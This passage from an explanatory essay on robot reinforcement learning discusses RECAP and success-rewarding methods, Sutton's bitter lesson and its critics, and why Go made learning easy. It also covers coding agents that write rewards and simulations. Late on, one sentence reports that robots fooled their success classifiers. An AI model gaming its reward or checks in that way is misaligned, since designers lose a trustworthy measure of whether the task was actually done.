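5. The model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is later put to work, the input is set to "positive".

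Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that only 30 remain. The robot has done in 50 steps what was expected to take 70, so the action at the start of that stretch is 20 steps better than expected. RECAP marks the action as positive if that margin exceeds a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualifies.

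RECAP resembles methods that copy a robot's own successes, but it can also pick out a good movement in an attempt that later failed. It marks actions as good or bad, so the model can learn what bad actions look like without being likely to repeat them. On a laundry task, RECAP did much better than PPO and another standard method trained on the same data.

Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items the robot finished per hour, and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. A policy that reaches 90% by halving its failures must start at about 80%, so these robots were already fairly competent before they practiced. On the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, the starting policy's success rate was already close to the maximum, and two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections mainly made it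 faster, by about 50%.

Amin and colleagues also used RECAP to remove one specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the starting policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The training used only these attempts and their verdicts, with no corrections or new demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues say the system isn't fully autonomous. It still relied on people to judge the robot's attempts, reset the scene and intervene. For the box task, each round of practice included 600 attempts without help and 360 with a person ready to step in.

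### When some attempts already succeed

A pretrained policy that succeeds 10% of the time produces about 30 successes to learn from in 300 attempts, whereas the untrained peg policy would almost certainly produce none. The pretrained policy also tends to fail late in the task or by a small margin, so a small change is often enough to turn a failure into a success.

Tsao and colleagues tested success visitation matching, their method of rewarding moments that resemble past successes, on policies with some skill. They chose four simulated tasks on which π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with 3.3 billion parameters, started at 10% to 30%. Practice raised the average to 90% with the success signal alone, and about twice as fast with the added reward. At each step, that reward is

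λ · log(f / (1 − f))

where f is the classifier's estimate that the current situation and action come from a successful attempt rather than a failed one, and λ is a weight. The term is zero when f is 0.5. It is positive when the moment looks more like a success and negative when it looks more like a failure, and the algorithm limits its size so that it can't grow without bound.

A robot that starts with some skill may still need more than a success signal. Tsao and colleagues also tested a real arm whose policy had learned from more than 60,000 recordings of many tasks, with a person giving the reward. With only the success signal, the policy failed to improve at placing an object in a pot or opening a drawer. With the added term, its success rate passed 80% on both tasks and on covering a knife with a cloth. The classifier's first examples of success came from a policy trained on human recordings.

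### Where the human work went

RECAP relies on far more human input than HIL-SERL, most of it supplied before training on a particular task begins. Its tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations would take one person at least ten years of full-time work. The two rounds of box practice took at most 320 robot hours, at no more than 10 minutes per attempt. The demonstrations contain much of what a designer would otherwise have to build into a shaped reward or a bank of starting states, such as how to grasp an object and which step comes next.

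This human input is also easier to reuse. A dense reward for stacking bricks is of little use for making coffee, whereas the same pretrained model was the starting point for espresso, laundry and boxes. Each task still needed its own demonstrations, verdicts, resets and sometimes corrections. Nobody had to write a formula for progress, but people spent a good deal of time on this work.

A robot that relies on pretraining explores mostly near what it already does. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, meaning that new solutions have to come from the policy's own randomness or from a person who steps in. That works for a robot that folds a shirt with the collar the wrong way round, since it sometimes gets the collar right. On a task unlike anything in the demonstrations, the robot would rarely or never succeed, and someone would again have to demonstrate the task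 or design an easier starting point.

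## Would more computation remove the need for human structure?

Even a robot with a large pretrained policy needs people to demonstrate new tasks, judge its attempts and reset the scene. Some researchers expect this work to dwindle as computers become cheaper. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made their best-known argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge.

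Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that uses far more computation for search or learning overtakes theirs. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

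Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but argues that in practice working on one takes time away from the other. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method so that it gains less from extra computation, he argues. He would build in only "meta-methods" that let a machine make its own discoveries.

Whether this applies to robots depends on what "need" means. A robot might learn a skill without help if it could practise forever, but still need help to learn it at an affordable price. If it does need help, a person may or may not have to provide it again for every new task. The bitter lesson is mainly an argument about price, because it relies on computation getting cheaper.

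### Learning with unlimited practice

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) make the boldest claim about what is possible in principle. They hypothesize that perception, planning, motor control and other abilities can all be understood as ways of maximizing reward. In one example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognize pebbles, handle them, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. They also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would acquire such abilities. Their evidence includes robots that learned to grasp objects with QT-Opt.

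TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its proponents repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. For the peg task, the hypothesis is close to a truism, because a policy that reliably earns the reward from camera images must in some sense be able to find the hole. But this doesn't explain how a robot would acquire such a policy.

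Silver and colleagues concede much of this. They offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner needs, and they accept that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in biases. They also write that in long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible." A reward that arrives only after a long assembly provides no such feedback. They answer that a learner can create more frequent signals for itself by predicting future rewards or observations. DayDreamer's robots predicted both, but they still received a reward for each grasp.

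The conjecture also requires a rich environment. An agent needs many abilities to collect pebbles on a beach, but few to work at a table with one peg and one board. Someone who wants a robot to learn broad skills from a simple reward has to build a varied simulator or train the robot in the real world.

Animals provide an argument for built-in structure. Silver and colleagues themselves give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn how. The gazelle's built-in abilities evolved without an engineer, though. Another article from TechTalks treats evolution as proof that the reward hypothesis is valid in principle but warns that its practical requirements are hefty. If evolution counts as trial and error with survival and reproduction as the reward, then the gazelle is evidence that structure matters and that people don't have to supply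 it. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and no robotics laboratory has that much time.

Sergey Levine, who helped develop guided policy search, suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people build up most of their knowledge during their lives. A person who has never controlled a robot arm with a joystick could probably still use one to open a door after some fumbling, although humans didn't evolve to use joysticks. Levine cautioned that he isn't a biologist. The example shows that people adapt quickly, but that ability may itself be inherited.

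The no-free-lunch theorem provides a more abstract argument. Suppose a robot can choose among eight movements, each with an independent 50% chance of working. Trying three of them gives the robot no information about the other five, so no rule for choosing the fourth is better than any other. More generally, the theorem shows that all search methods that never repeat an option perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options. A method can therefore beat blind search only on problems with some regularity that it happens to suit.

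Every successful learner therefore relies on some assumption about the world, but the assumption needn't be about pegs. Similar movements usually have similar effects, and objects usually stay where they are until something moves them. A learner can exploit these regularities in any task, so the theorem doesn't imply that a person must add new structure for each one.

The theorem also doesn't rule out success by brute force. The robot with eight movements will find one that works, if there is one, within eight tries. But if a robot had only two options at each of the 375 steps in a 15-second attempt, it would have about 10¹¹³ possible sequences, too many to search without assumptions that narrow them down.

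### What Go supplied

The strongest precedent for removing human knowledge is the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. The motive, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017), was that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes four differences between AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, starting with random play. Its only input was the position of the stones, without human-designed features. It used one neural network instead of two, and a simpler search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in several board games within 24 hours, given only their rules.

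More computation can't fully explain AlphaGo Zero's improvement over earlier versions, because it used less computing power than they did, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It still needed a lot of computing power and played about 5 million training games to surpass AlphaGo. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, told Axios that this was "vastly more" than the champion Lee Sedol had played.

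A robot could in fact match that number. At 15 seconds each, 5 million attempts would take one arm about two years and five months without a break, and 64,000 simulated scenes about 20 minutes of simulated time. The harder thing to match is what Go gives a learner in each game:

| Go supplies | Benefit to the learner | The peg task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The program can look many moves ahead without error, and the game is the same after training | A simulator only approximates friction and contact |
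| Free resets | The next game starts at once | On a real table, somebody or something has to pull the peg out |
| An opponent of equal strength | The program wins about half its games from the start | The hole is just as narrow for a beginner as for an expert |
| A definite end and winner | Even random players finish a game and get a result | An untrained arm may never insert the peg, and detecting success may take extra sensors |

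*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the last row's point that a game often gives its sparse reward within a fixed time, while an untrained robot policy may never finish a task.

The matched opponent is probably the most underrated advantage. Two copies of the same program each win about half the time, so each result gives close to one bit of information, the maximum possible and about 8,000 times as much as an attempt by the untrained peg policy. The opponent improves along with the Go program, so the success rate stays near 50%. Self-play is therefore an automatic curriculum, and nobody has to design easier versions of Go for the program to start on.

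Robots can get some of these benefits in simulation. A simulator provides resets and an exact success test, and a bank of starting states that favours half-mastered situations partly replaces the opponent. This is how AlphaNIST could follow AlphaGo Zero's example fairly closely. But people had to build the simulator and the bank, whereas the rules of Go already existed.

Mathewson gives an example from a video game that had nearly everything on the list. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, earned rewards for a weighted mixture of events. Experts on the game chose the events and weights at the start of the project, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times. When OpenAI trained an agent with rewards only for winning and losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and "somewhat plateaued in the middle." The agent did learn, so the shaped reward wasn't strictly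 necessary, but avoiding a roughly tenfold increase in an already large amount of training is a good reason to keep it.

### What more computation buys

Suppose a robot has to get through a series of stages and completes each by chance once in 20 tries, as in the earlier peg example. A thousand times more computation would let it attempt a task with two extra stages, which needs 400 times as many tries, but not three, which needs 8,000 times as many. If the cost of computation halved every two years, this thousandfold increase would take about 20 years.

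Simply running more random attempts is therefore a poor strategy. Sutton's argument doesn't depend on it, because the methods he favours use computation to learn, and learning can reduce the number of attempts needed. Varying the starting states reduced that number for the peg task. The question is then how much someone needed to know about pegs to set up those starting states.

Cheaper chips don't shorten the time a physical robot needs for each attempt. In an interview, Levine takes the bitter lesson to mean that researchers should develop general algorithms and machines that collect their own experience. He says that collecting experience is easy in a simulated board game but very hard in the real world.

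In *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the bitter lesson omits most of what a solution requires. He says people should also count the human ingenuity that goes into network designs, training procedures and labelled data. He calls replacing hand-written rules with a huge training set "sleight of hand", because people now put their knowledge into the labels.

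One of Brooks's examples is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks considers it pedantic to make a network learn this and expects that doing so would make training take many times more computation. Sutton also mentions convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision networks retain.

DRIFT's encoder tests suggest that training data can sometimes replace image-specific structure built into the network. The best encoder was a pretrained transformer, whose design is less specialized for images than that of the convolutional network it beat, though the two also differed in other ways.

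Brooks also complains that networks lack colour constancy, the human ability to recognize a colour under different lighting. He describes a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, although the two have different colours. Squint, which learned to see from reward alone, had a similar weakness. Its designers reduced it by varying the colours in training.

Brooks also warned that progress in chips was slowing and that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. These limits matter less for specialized policies than for large pretrained models. AlphaNIST's shared policy, for example, needed the equivalent of 17 days on a single graphics processor.

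The best reply to Brooks is that some of the human work is done only once. Suppose that shaping a reward by hand takes 40 hours per task, while a general system takes 20,000 hours of demonstrations to build and then two hours of human work per task. The general system saves 38 hours on each task, so it requires less work overall after about 526 tasks (20,000/38). Brooks is right to count the 20,000 hours, and a factory with ten tasks would do better to shape each reward by hand. For a company that wants robots to do thousands of jobs, the two hours per task matter more.

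Reusable structure can still do harm if it excludes good solutions. In a comment below Brooks's essay, a reader sensibly proposes that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong answers without ruling out any right ones. Potential-based shaping meets this standard in theory, since it leaves the best policy unchanged. The wrist speed that designers chose for the PR2's bottle task does not meet it, because a different speed might have worked better.

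Researchers also disagree about what counts as built-in knowledge. One critic considers 3D representations hand-crafted, and therefore a target of the bitter lesson. Brown University (2026) replies that ordinary video from one camera lacks the information needed for fine manipulation, and that 3D is unlike a grammar devised by linguists. If this is right, giving a robot point clouds is more like giving it a better sensor than giving it a hint. The comparison works best when a depth camera measures the points, because a simulator that calculates them from perfect models of every part gives the robot cleaner information than any camera would.

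### Who prepares the next task?

Even if structure remains necessary, people might not have to create it for each task. Mathewson wants to apply the bitter lesson to reward design. He separates the problem of maximizing a given reward from that of where the reward comes from, and thinks researchers have neglected the second. In games, people program both the environment and its rewards, but, he writes, "we do not program the world." If each new goal requires an expert to write a reward function, reinforcement learning won't spread far beyond the laboratory.

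Mathewson wants to eliminate hand-coding, but he doesn't expect people to disappear from the process. He proposes collecting human judgements in large datasets and learning reward models from them. Robometer and RoboReward largely follow this plan, with mixed success.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, whereas a judge who approves the recipe on paper only predicts the result. By this standard, a person who checks whether a robot has made an espresso also provides a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that judging actions in advance limits an agent to strategies that its judges already appreciate.

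"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests letting users choose the goal through a neural network that selects signals from the environment and combines them into a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. For a robot, the signals might include forces, distances and energy use. The user's satisfaction is then used to adjust the network, so a little human feedback guides a lot of autonomous learning.

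*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, what happens when they conflict, or how the agent would avoid exploiting them. The last problem has already occurred with robots that fooled their success classifiers. Conflicts are also common. For example, an owner may want a robot to be both fast and gentle. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* says that translating goals into a single number is especially burdensome when there are several objectives, and advises treating every reward function as a slightly incorrect version of what its designer wants.

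Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents, including the Rubik's Cube hand, did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They think agents that act in the real world can now do so. But one of their main examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started from around 100,000 proofs based on human work before generating 100 million more. It is a good example of an agent generating far more data than humans gave it, but it still began with human data, whereas AlphaGo Zero used none.

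In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder thinks robots should take a similar route. He draws on the history of language models, which first imitated enormous amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. He expects robots to learn first from recordings of people and then by practice in conventional simulators modelled on real scenes. He argues that imitation alone won't make robots reliable enough and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He points to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI pretrained partly on first-person video and recordings of people steering robots, and which can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

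Vedder and Sutton interpret the same lesson differently. Vedder considers large-scale imitation of human data part of it. Sutton, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, has predicted that people will come to see language models as a "momentary fixation". The evidence from robots favours Vedder for the near term, because a policy can improve from a success signal only if it already succeeds sometimes. Sutton may still be right about the long term, since imitation helps little with skills that nobody has recorded.

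Vedder's route also moves a lot of work into the simulator. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that training in simulation produced a humanoid that could walk without further adjustment, but that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, adds that building a simulation with the properties that determine success is labour-intensive. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software meant to turn one physical task into many reusable simulated worlds. World Labs, which has a commercial interest in this approach, also says that each new task or environment can currently require substantial manual effort.

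Yunlong Song had this shifting of work in mind when he called much of robot reinforcement learning imitation in disguise. In a June 2026 post, he argues that human experts transfer the task to the robot through reward shaping, curricula, initialization, environment design and "various tricks", and so provide demonstrations indirectly. This description fits the step-by-step Lego reward well, but it fits less well where robots found techniques that nobody had in mind, such as AlphaNIST's tapping a nut around its thread. A designer can make a task learnable without knowing how the robot will do it, so Song's argument is more convincing about why learning succeeds than about what the robot learns.

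Computation could also reduce the human work for each task by automating the engineering. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators, who use coding agents to set up simulations and write reward functions for complex tasks, without demonstrations. For example, if a robot keeps failing to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can change the box's shape or rewrite the reward. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 struggled to design several parts of an environment together, but coding agents have improved a lot since then.

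Structure written by a coding agent is still specific to the task, and the agent learned to write it largely from human work. But most of the practical objection to such structure disappears if no engineer has to spend a week on each new peg. O'Shei warns that the bottleneck then moves to testing, because a policy trained this way adapts to whatever the agent assumed about friction, sensor noise and the play in the robot's joints. Those assumptions can be wrong in ways that show up only in tests on a real robot, which faster computers don't shorten.
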